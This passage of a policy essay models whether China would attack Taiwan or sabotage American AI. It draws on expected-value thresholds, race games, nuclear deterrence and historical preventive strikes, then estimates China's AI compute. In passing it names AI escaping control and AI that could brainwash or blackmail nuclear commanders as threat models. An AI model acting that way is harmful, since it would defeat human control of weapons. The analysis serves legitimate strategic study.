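Here q₀ is the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage and acts on it if nobody attacks, and q₁ is the same chance after an attack. L is what the attacker would lose if the rival did so. C is the attacker's expected losses from the attack itself, including those from possible defeat or nuclear war.

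Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100 and C is 40, so that an attack would on average harm China two-fifths as much as living under American domination. Suppose also that an attack halves the risk.

The attack halves q₀. If q₀ starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.15, a gain of 15. That is far less than the loss of 40 from attacking, so the attack fails the test. If q₀ starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.45, and the gain of 45 narrowly exceeds the loss, so the attack passes. The break-even point is a starting q₀ of 0.8.

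At a q₀ of 0.3, even an attack that removed the danger completely would gain only 30, which is still less than the war would lose. A leader therefore can't make up for weak evidence of the danger with a very good war plan, unless the war's losses were also small.

Halving the risk is also a generous assumption. In *AI 2027*, a late blockade would cut American compute by a fifth. If it lowered the risk by only the same share, the gain could never exceed 20, even if American domination were otherwise certain.

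An attack could also make q₁ higher than q₀, so that the war brought what China feared closer. A country at war tends to worry less about whether a weapon is safe or affordable, and the United States might pool its companies' chips and turn them over to the military.

### What has to be true for q₀ to be high

The danger is real only if transformative AI is near, the United States turns it into a decisive advantage before China catches up, and Washington then uses that advantage against China. The probability of all three, q₀, is the product of the chance of each step given the ones before it. If a Chinese official put those chances at 60, 40 and 50 per cent, q₀ would be 0.12 and a halving attack would gain 6. For q₀ to reach the break-even point of 0.8, he would need to be about 93 per cent sure of every step.

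This way of counting can understate the danger, because whatever convinced an official that superintelligence was a year away would probably also make him more confident that its owner could dominate everyone else. The last step also doesn't require an American attack, since a Chinese government that knew America could disarm it might give way on Taiwan before anyone made a threat.

The middle step is the most disputed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects very capable AI to come from many small advances and to arrive in some fields long before others. Factories would still have to make whatever the AI designed, and scientists would have to check its discoveries. He concludes that neither country is likely to face a single moment when the other gains complete control. If he is right, a seven-month lag would put China at some disadvantage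 in each field but would not leave it helpless in all of them at once.

### What nuclear weapons do to the value of a lead

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon returned to the same step in a chapter for Perry World House. He thinks AI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that even huge AI-driven growth would not let the United States conquer a nuclear-armed country, or give it much power to coerce such a country over that country's most vital interests.

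To protect itself from Chinese nuclear retaliation, the United States would need to destroy China's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time, and China could use decoys to make the search harder. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. A superintelligent adviser might give the president a 99 per cent estimate of success, but the president would have no way to check it.

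Fearon takes cyberattacks seriously but expects their effects to be temporary. If American AI shut down China's nuclear command system, the United States would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the system. China could reduce the danger by disconnecting more of it from outside networks.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys. A government facing a very good missile shield could still deliver nuclear weapons by smuggling small bombs into the other country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Fearon makes one large exception, for AI that can brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about that.

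His argument changes the threshold a lot. If a Chinese leader is 90 per cent sure of each step, q₀ is 0.73 and an attack is worth about 36. If trust in his own nuclear forces lowers his confidence in the middle step to 30 per cent, q₀ drops to 0.24 and the attack is worth about 12.

Nuclear weapons also raise C, because a war over Taiwan could bring in the United States. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Beijing might expect to outbid Washington over Taiwan, but it would still be risking its own cities to remove a danger that its nuclear forces may already contain.

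A hawk could make the preventive argument that China should act now because those forces work today but might not in three years. But if the worry is that American AI will find China's submarines, building more submarines and decoys addresses it more directly than blockading Taiwan.

Fearon finds it unhelpful to reason about a superintelligence that nobody can describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to picture and still be likely. They suggest that asking whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

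These replies show that Fearon can't prove his case, but they give a Chinese leader little reason to put the probability of the middle step at 93 per cent. If nobody can say what superintelligence could do, it is hard to justify a war that is worth fighting only if the country that has superintelligence is nearly certain to dominate China. The more serious gap in Fearon's argument is that nuclear weapons deter invasion much better than they deter subversion. He himself expects AI to help people run campaigns that destroy trust in governments. Nuclear missiles would do little to reassure a Communist Party that feared losing power to American propaganda or to a coup nobody could trace.

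### Attacking compared with the next-best option

The threshold compares attacking with doing nothing, but Beijing has other choices. When q₀ is 0.9, doing nothing has an expected loss of 90. Attacking lowers the risk to 0.45 and the expected loss to 45, but the attack itself adds a loss of 40, for a total of 85. Suppose China could instead lower the risk to 0.6 by spending 5 on protecting its nuclear forces, making more chips and stealing American research. The total would be 65, so attacking would not be the best choice even though it is better than doing nothing.

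The better test is therefore (qₐ − q₁) × L > C − Cₐ, where qₐ is the risk under the best alternative and Cₐ is the cost of that alternative. In the example, the attack would reduce the risk by 15 points more than the alternative would, at an extra cost of 35.

Beijing could also wait, learn more and attack later, but an attack would do less once the chips have left Taiwan. If the outcome Beijing fears would be a loss of 100, an attack today that halves a risk of 0.3 gains 15. If alarming evidence raises the risk to 0.9 a year later, but a blockade then removes only a fifth of it, the gain is 18. If either action would bring Beijing losses of 40, neither is worth it, and there may never be a good time to attack.

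A lab merger has to pass the same test, but it would directly harm China far less than an attack. If the loss were 2, the merger would only need to lower the risk of American domination by 2 percentage points. A leader who put that risk at one in ten could sensibly order such a merger while rejecting any attack. The merger could still fail the test if it slowed Chinese research or led Washington to merge American AI companies.

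### The conditions that make preventive attack likelier

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI without assuming specific numbers. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in the paper's framework.

The pressure to attack depends first on the expected shift in power. It is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the change to be fast and lasting. Beijing could expect explosive growth but doubt that the advantage would last, since Chinese companies have so far matched most American models within months. A lead raises q₀ much less if other countries can copy it.

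The threshold also depends on how well an attack would work, which is the difference between q₀ and q₁. A blockade of Taiwan would stop only new chips, so it would weaken an American lead most if that lead depended on years of further building, and least if it depended on better algorithms.

Burdette and Demelash also consider how each form of attack could hurt the attacker. A leader who wants to slow American AI with a blockade has to explain why sabotage, which would hurt the attacker less, wouldn't be enough. A war over Taiwan could bring sanctions, lost trade and a fight with the US Navy.

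The last variable is whether leaders expect conflict anyway, either as a war or as demands they could not accept. If Beijing saw an even chance of a later war that would also bring a loss of 40, keeping the peace today would carry an expected loss of 20. An attack that removed this risk would then add only 20, and the break-even value of q₀ would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Chinese leaders who thought war with America inevitable could therefore decide to attack even if they had only moderate fears about AI.

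RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think preventive war is relatively more likely when a country wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent someone else from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, keeps this conclusion.

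That weakens the theory that fear of American AI will drive China to attack, because an attack by the country without AGI is less likely than an attack by the country with it. A likely reason is that a country with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new weapons, while a country without it has to fight based on a forecast. But if the country with AGI is more likely to attack, Beijing also has to worry about an American attack on China's AI industry, and putting all its best chips in one place would be a mistake.

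### Racing as a game between two countries

Whether China should merge its labs is mostly a question about racing, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a small model of such a race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. They choose simultaneously, with the same information, and exactly one of them will reach AGI first.

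The country that comes first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between the great powers.

A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is another prisoner's dilemma, with acceleration in place of sabotage.

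If c is larger, holding back together becomes stable, because neither country gains by accelerating alone. Accelerating together is also stable, because a country whose rival is already accelerating can't avoid c by slowing down and would only lower its own chance of being first.

For illustration, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is a quarter, then accelerating alone brings an improvement of 20.

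| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

In the model, whether China should race depends on whether the United States is already racing. If American companies have already imposed the shared danger on everyone, China faces it whether or not it joins in, so anything that improves its chance of being first is worth doing. A merger that raised this chance from 10 to 20 per cent would be worth 8. If the United States were holding back, the same merger would bring a shared loss of 10 or 30 and would not be worth it.

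Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with smaller payoffs along the way. Suppose each country sticks to one pace throughout. Holding back together is stable if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G − H

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. G is what a country earns in an ordinary round when both hold back, and H is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the numbers in the table and a shared cost of 10, the expression in square brackets equals 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, holding back has to pay only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to pay 10 more. So the closer both governments think AGI is, the harder it becomes for them to show restraint, even if nothing else has changed.

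In another version of the model, one country's cheating makes both accelerate permanently. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, that threat can keep both at the baseline pace, as long as each country does better per round when both hold back than when both race. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

The model treats the two countries as equals, although China is behind and has fewer chips. It also assumes that neither can attack. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second might be an advantage, since the follower can learn from the leader's work. If that were true of China, which has done well by following closely, the case for a costly national project would be weaker.

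Philip Root's 2026 game for RAND does include attacks, and both countries choose sabotage, as noted in the discussion of *AI 2027*. His last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse of AI or AI that escapes control. These could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate in keeping the most dangerous systems from spreading. In both models, fear of the technology can help the countries cooperate, while fear of the other country's victory pushes them towards racing or sabotage.

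### Mutual sabotage and the Manhattan Trap

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects, and that the threat of this could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if any state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

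*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a superpower would feel threatened whether its rival kept control of a superintelligence or lost it, so it would not wait to find out which happened. By that reasoning, a Chinese attack on American AI could be rational. But the paper starts with covert sabotage, and a leader who followed its logic would try hacking well before he used the navy.

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would work. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Spies would be unlikely to provide information good enough to start a war over, and there is no obvious point at which a project has gone too far. Each side would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and could easily conclude that one had happened when it hadn't.

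Taiwan is a partial exception to the first objection. Its chip industry is close to the Chinese coast and outside American territory, so the PLA can reach it far more easily than data centres in Virginia. The other objections still apply, perhaps with more force, because a blockade would have to begin long before any breakthrough to have much effect.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a different argument in "The Manhattan Trap" (2024), which they wrote mainly with the United States in mind. Countries race for superintelligence because they believe it will bring a decisive advantage. If that is true and other governments know it, they have strong reason to stop the leader, even by war. Racing also leaves less time to make the AI safe, and whoever controls it could become a dictator at home. The assumptions that make the race attractive therefore also make it extremely dangerous. Katzke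 and Futerman conclude that the two countries would do better to cooperate if each could trust the other to do the same. This case corresponds to the column in the table above where the shared cost is 30.

The argument applies to China as well. Washington would see a secretive national project to build superintelligence as a sign that Beijing was trying to win outright, and on these assumptions it would have a reason to attack. A milder merger, in which companies shared methods or chips but kept selling their own products, would look much less like a bid for world domination.

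Katzke and Futerman's warning depends on governments believing in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction until they experience it directly. They find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they note that destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. But they can picture a government risking nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race would also make an ordinary crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

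That last possibility is more plausible than a war planned around AI. A collision between coast guard ships could start the crisis, and fear about American AI could then make Chinese leaders less willing to back down. The fear would only have to change a close decision, which requires a much smaller q₀ than starting a war without an existing crisis.

### Restraint and riding out the transition

If the commitment problem causes the danger, the stronger side could reduce it by making its promises more believable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants Washington to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that Beijing does not conclude that America means to dominate it. This would lower the last part of q₀, the chance that America uses its advantage.

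Mazarr concedes that promises won't be enough between governments that trust each other so little. Fearon's 1995 argument explains why. An American promise matters most after the United States has pulled far ahead, when it would be easiest to break. A commitment would do more if breaking it took time and other countries could see it happen.

Brundage describes one way to get closer to this. A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second. If inspectors knew where the most advanced chips were and how their owners had used them, they could work out how much computing power was unaccounted for, and a large training run would be hard to hide. This system would help with the problem Debs and Monteiro identified, but it could miss advances that needed little compute, and it would take years to negotiate and build.

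The other remedy doesn't depend on trust. Alongside the promises he proposes, Mazarr wants the United States to spread out and protect its data centres, improve its cyber defences, prepare the public for disruption, and keep investing in AI so that it never falls far behind. Frelinger and Mueller would add defences against an opponent's fast-changing AI weapons. Their strategy is to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

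These proposals are addressed to Washington, but most of them would suit Beijing at least as well. China could disperse its missiles and data centres, isolate its nuclear command system and keep its companies no more than a few months behind the American ones. It could start all of this without American consent. If the fear of superintelligence proved unfounded, China would have wasted some money but would not have fought a war.

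## What states did when they feared a rival's new weapon

Governments have faced similar choices before, mostly over nuclear weapons. Leaders who believed a rival was about to get a weapon they could hardly tolerate had to decide whether to attack, stop it another way, or accept it. If the theory is right, they attacked only when they were very sure of the danger, an attack would remove much of it, and they could bear the war that followed.

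### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–50

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build one. Burdette and Demelash consider having a monopoly to protect the more dangerous position.

Some Americans did want to attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that bombing an enemy's air power at its source was a form of defence. In December 1947, a board that had studied atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the country to rethink what counted as aggression, so that its forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, sent the report to President Truman. They marked the paragraphs on aggression for his attention and didn't argue against them.

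Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war, and he later wrote that war prevents only peace. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force removed him from his post.

Many Americans thought their country should never strike first, and the expected results of a strike were also poor. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It also concluded that the attacks would not break the public's will to fight and might strengthen it. Planners also thought the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. An attack would have started a huge war and left much of the danger in place.

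The Soviet atomic test came far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper, forecast that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. It treated the day the Soviets had 200 bombs as a critical date, because 100 bombs landing on American targets would seriously damage the country.

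American leaders therefore had a forecast with a deadline, as would a Chinese leader who believed *AI 2027*. The United States built the larger forces and better defences that the paper had called for.

### The United States and China's bomb, 1963–64

President Kennedy came closer to attacking when China was developing nuclear weapons. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that he and his advisers did more than talk about an attack. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable.

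That April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in a covering memo General Curtis LeMay called open force unrealistic, because China might retaliate and nobody could make it obey a ban it had signed under pressure. He thought force would work better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

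Kennedy tried to get that approval. In July he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, a suspected reactor site deep inside China, without being shot down. He didn't want another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

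During Kennedy's first two years, nobody in his government made a full study of what a Chinese bomb would change. When Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in 1963, he concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China, but China's could not reach the United States, so Beijing would probably stay cautious. Kennedy probably had not seen the study when he was assassinated that November.

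In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought an attack might delay China by four or five years, but by then China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. American intelligence might have missed some sites. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame Washington. Bundy disliked a summary of Johnson's earlier findings because he thought it played down the political effects of a Chinese bomb.

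On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed. He was weeks away from an election, running as the peace candidate, and was trying to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. The advisers kept the option of attacking if fighting broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

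An attack might well have gone wrong, because American intelligence had misunderstood the programme. China's first bomb used enriched uranium, but CIA analysts had assumed it would use plutonium. They thought Baotou had a plutonium reactor, when it actually made a material needed for enrichment. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson thought China might never finish, had produced uranium for a bomb by January 1964. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists predicted that it would take place within six to eight months.

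Beijing could make the same kind of mistake about American AI, by blockading Taiwan for its chips when better algorithms mattered more.

Burr and Richelson note that China did not attack its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared, and they think an American attack on China would have done far more harm than good. The United States learned to live with the Chinese bomb, partly by reassuring its allies and restricting sales of advanced technology to China. But someone had to tell the president's advisers that the danger was bearable, and a Chinese leader whose officials are afraid to contradict him might never read a study like Robert Johnson's.

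### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union had its own reasons to fear China's bomb. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August, while the fighting continued, Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat also asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on them. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, believes Moscow seriously considered attacking, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry out its threat.

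By then China had nuclear weapons, though few ways to deliver them. Moscow could not be certain of destroying all the weapons, and even a successful strike could have led to a long war against an enormous army. The two governments returned to talks that autumn, so the threat may have helped restart negotiations without an attack.

China had been a nuclear power since 1964, but the Soviet Union made its threat only when the two countries were already fighting. This fits the idea that fear of a new technology is most dangerous when it makes an existing crisis worse.

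### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. France had sold it to Iraq for peaceful use, and international inspectors monitored it. But Iraq had already fought Israel in more than one war, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to build several nuclear bombs and that Israel would not survive them.

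The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, at war with Iran, did not start another war in response. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further.

How much time Israel gained by destroying the reactor is still disputed. The attack gave Iraq a reason to hide its nuclear work, and Iraq went on to build a larger secret programme based on enriched uranium. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear plants because it didn't know where they were, or even that they existed.

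In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush expected the bombing to be easy but refused, because he thought an unannounced, unprovoked attack would cause "severe blowback". Israel itself bombed the reactor that September. Syria bulldozed the ruins and didn't retaliate, and few foreign leaders complained.

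Bush and the Israeli government knew about the same building, and both thought bombers could destroy it. The main difference was that Israel saw a Syrian nuclear bomb as a threat to its existence.

### What predicts an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for patterns in all the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted any use of force intended to delay another country's bomb as an attack.

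States rarely attacked nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann counts "more than a dozen" attacks from 1941 until he wrote his survey around 2012, most of them during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) lists the raids on Osiraq and al Kibar as the only two in peacetime.

Countries were much more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the country seeking the bomb had a highly authoritarian government, or if their foreign-policy interests were very different. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, records that other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for past conflict. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model includes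 every important factor.

In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not deter states from attacking. Governments accepted serious consequences when a rival's bomb frightened them enough. This counts against the view that such consequences will hold Beijing back.

But the prospect of harm to the attacker did matter in individual cases. Fuhrmann himself thinks it helped stop the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about foreign condemnation.

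This may be partly because the study combined attacks with plans that were never carried out. The harm a government expects to suffer could have little effect on whether it considers an attack but still determine whether it carries one out. The targets also had no nuclear weapons, so they could not have destroyed the attacker's cities, whereas the United States could destroy China's.

The finding about authoritarian governments is also hard to apply to China. Attackers feared that a dictator would be reckless with the bomb, but the Communist Party has little reason to fear an American superintelligence less just because Americans elect their president. The finding about past conflict is easier to apply. China and the United States fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 but have not fought a war since.

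### The strikes on Iran

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli or American attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because neither country had fought an open war with Iran. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its nuclear programme over many sites, perhaps including secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites nine days later. These attacks are consistent with the finding about past conflict, because Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly twice in 2024. Those exchanges, and Israel's campaign against Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, had also left Iran less able to defend itself and hit back. Iran still responded to the 2025 attacks by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel.

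The doubts about whether bombing would work look better founded. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the attack, international inspectors could not confirm where it was. Iran also stopped cooperating with them, so other governments knew less about the programme than they had before the strikes.

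In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Iran retaliated by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which Fuhrmann had warned about. The first strikes may have done a lot of damage, but they did not prevent a second war within a year, and any gain from them has to be weighed against the harm of that war.

Beijing could face the same problem after a blockade of Taiwan. If the blockade slowed American AI by a year, China would have to maintain it, attack again or face the same fear once the United States had new fabs elsewhere. The blockade would also give Washington a stronger reason to build those fabs.

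### Japan and the oil embargo, 1941

People often compare the American chip controls to the oil embargo that came before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets and in practice cut off its oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in.

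Japan's leaders expected to run out of oil within about two years. The United States was building a much larger navy, so Japan's chances in a war would get worse. To get the oil back, Japan would probably have had to withdraw from China, which its leaders refused to do. They decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and to attack the American fleet to keep it from interfering. They knew the United States could produce far more ships and aircraft than Japan, but hoped it would tire of the war and negotiate.

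Japan captured the oilfields in early 1942. American submarines then sank so many of its tankers that very little oil was reaching Japan by early 1945, and it surrendered that summer.

The comparison is worrying because a much weaker country started a war it had little prospect of winning. Its leaders compared fighting with slow decline and wouldn't seriously consider retreat, which would have harmed the country far less. A Chinese government that ruled out coming second in AI could reason the same way.

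Japan wanted something in a third place and expected the United States to defend that place, so it struck American forces at the start. Chinese commanders planning a move on Taiwan might likewise want to hit American bases in Japan and Guam before the forces there could intervene. China would then be at war with a nuclear power from the first day, over a dispute about chips.

But chips are unlike oil in ways that make war less tempting:

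- A navy burns its oil and then stops. A data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running for years, though it falls behind.
- The embargo cut off nearly all of Japan's imported oil, and Japan produced very little itself. Chinese companies make some AI chips, smuggle others and can still buy some American ones legally.
- Japan could pump oil from a captured well. A captured fab would still need foreign machines, materials and repairs, so China might end up with an empty factory.

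The chip controls are more dangerous than the oil embargo on Japan because the United States hasn't named a concession that would end them. Japan knew roughly what it would have to give up to get its oil back, but even a Chinese leader who wanted to give way would not know what to offer.

### What separated attack from restraint

Most of the cases fit the theory, but not all.

| Case | Could the target hit back hard? | Could one attack remove most of the danger? | Result |
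|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–50 | Yes, in Western Europe | No | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Yes, against Taiwan and American bases | Doubtful | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes | Doubtful | Threats only |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Yes | No | Attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Not easily | For a time | Attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | To some extent | Yes | Attack |
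| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Yes, though weakened | No | Attack |

Osiraq and al Kibar were single reactors, and neither Iraq nor Syria was close to having a bomb. The programmes that survived were larger, better hidden or in countries that could start a much bigger war. The main exception is Japan, which lost the war it started. Iran is a partial exception, because its attackers thought it was unusually weak.

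It is harder to tell whether clearer evidence of danger made attacks more likely. Washington had little doubt in 1964 that China was about to test a bomb, but it did not attack. Israel attacked Iraq in 1981, though Iraq's intentions were much less certain. Leaders seem to have given more weight to what they thought they would lose than to how good their evidence was. Beijing might therefore act even if the evidence for superintelligence is weak.

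Leaders were also more restrained when they had other options. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but a deal ended the crisis for a few years. Other governments have targeted scientists instead of facilities. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes.

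There are too few cases to say how often frightened governments attack, and several involve the same countries. Iran, Israel and the United States all targeted Iraq, for example. The records are also uneven. Historians know about Kennedy's plans because the United States declassified them, whereas China has opened far less of its archive. Governments that never considered attacking a rival's new weapon left little to count, so a study of governments that did consider it will make attacks look more common than they are. Attacks may be becoming more frequent, though. Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* reports an overall increase between 1942 and 2023.

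The biggest problem with comparing these cases to China's is that nearly all these governments considered attacking the weapons programme itself, whereas China would be cutting off a supplier in Taiwan.

The closest match is the Allied attacks on the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. Fuhrmann estimates the resulting delay at a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water and equipment home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

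The Allies kept attacking the plant because they saw it as the main bottleneck in a German bomb project. They were already at war with Germany, which occupied Norway, so the raids could not start a war, whereas a blockade of Taiwan could. If China and the United States were already fighting over something else, TSMC's fabs would be a much more tempting target, just as China's nuclear sites would have been for President Johnson's advisers if war had come in 1964.

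## What merging China's AI labs would gain and lose

Merging the labs makes sense for Beijing only if it would make Chinese AI stronger than leaving them alone or intervening more mildly would. That depends on how much compute China has, who holds it and how well a single organisation would use it.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based partly on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had gone to China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent to the United States.

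The highest figure comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. The total is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined rated speed.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
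| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer reached the same total by estimating how much AI work the country does. This match gives only limited support, because the second estimate assumes that a fifth of all Chinese chips are busy at any moment. If the true share were a tenth, that estimate would double.

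More than a third of this compute is in foreign data centres, and the American rule of November 2026 could cut off China's access to it. Merging the labs would not prevent that.

A merger would not produce more chips either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while those Nvidia ships will have that of 23 million. Huawei's main problem is its supply of high-bandwidth memory. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and if it had only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

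### Who holds it

Epoch AI left the split between Chinese companies for later work. Spending plans and a few disclosures give a rough picture:

- ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Aesop Academy (2026).
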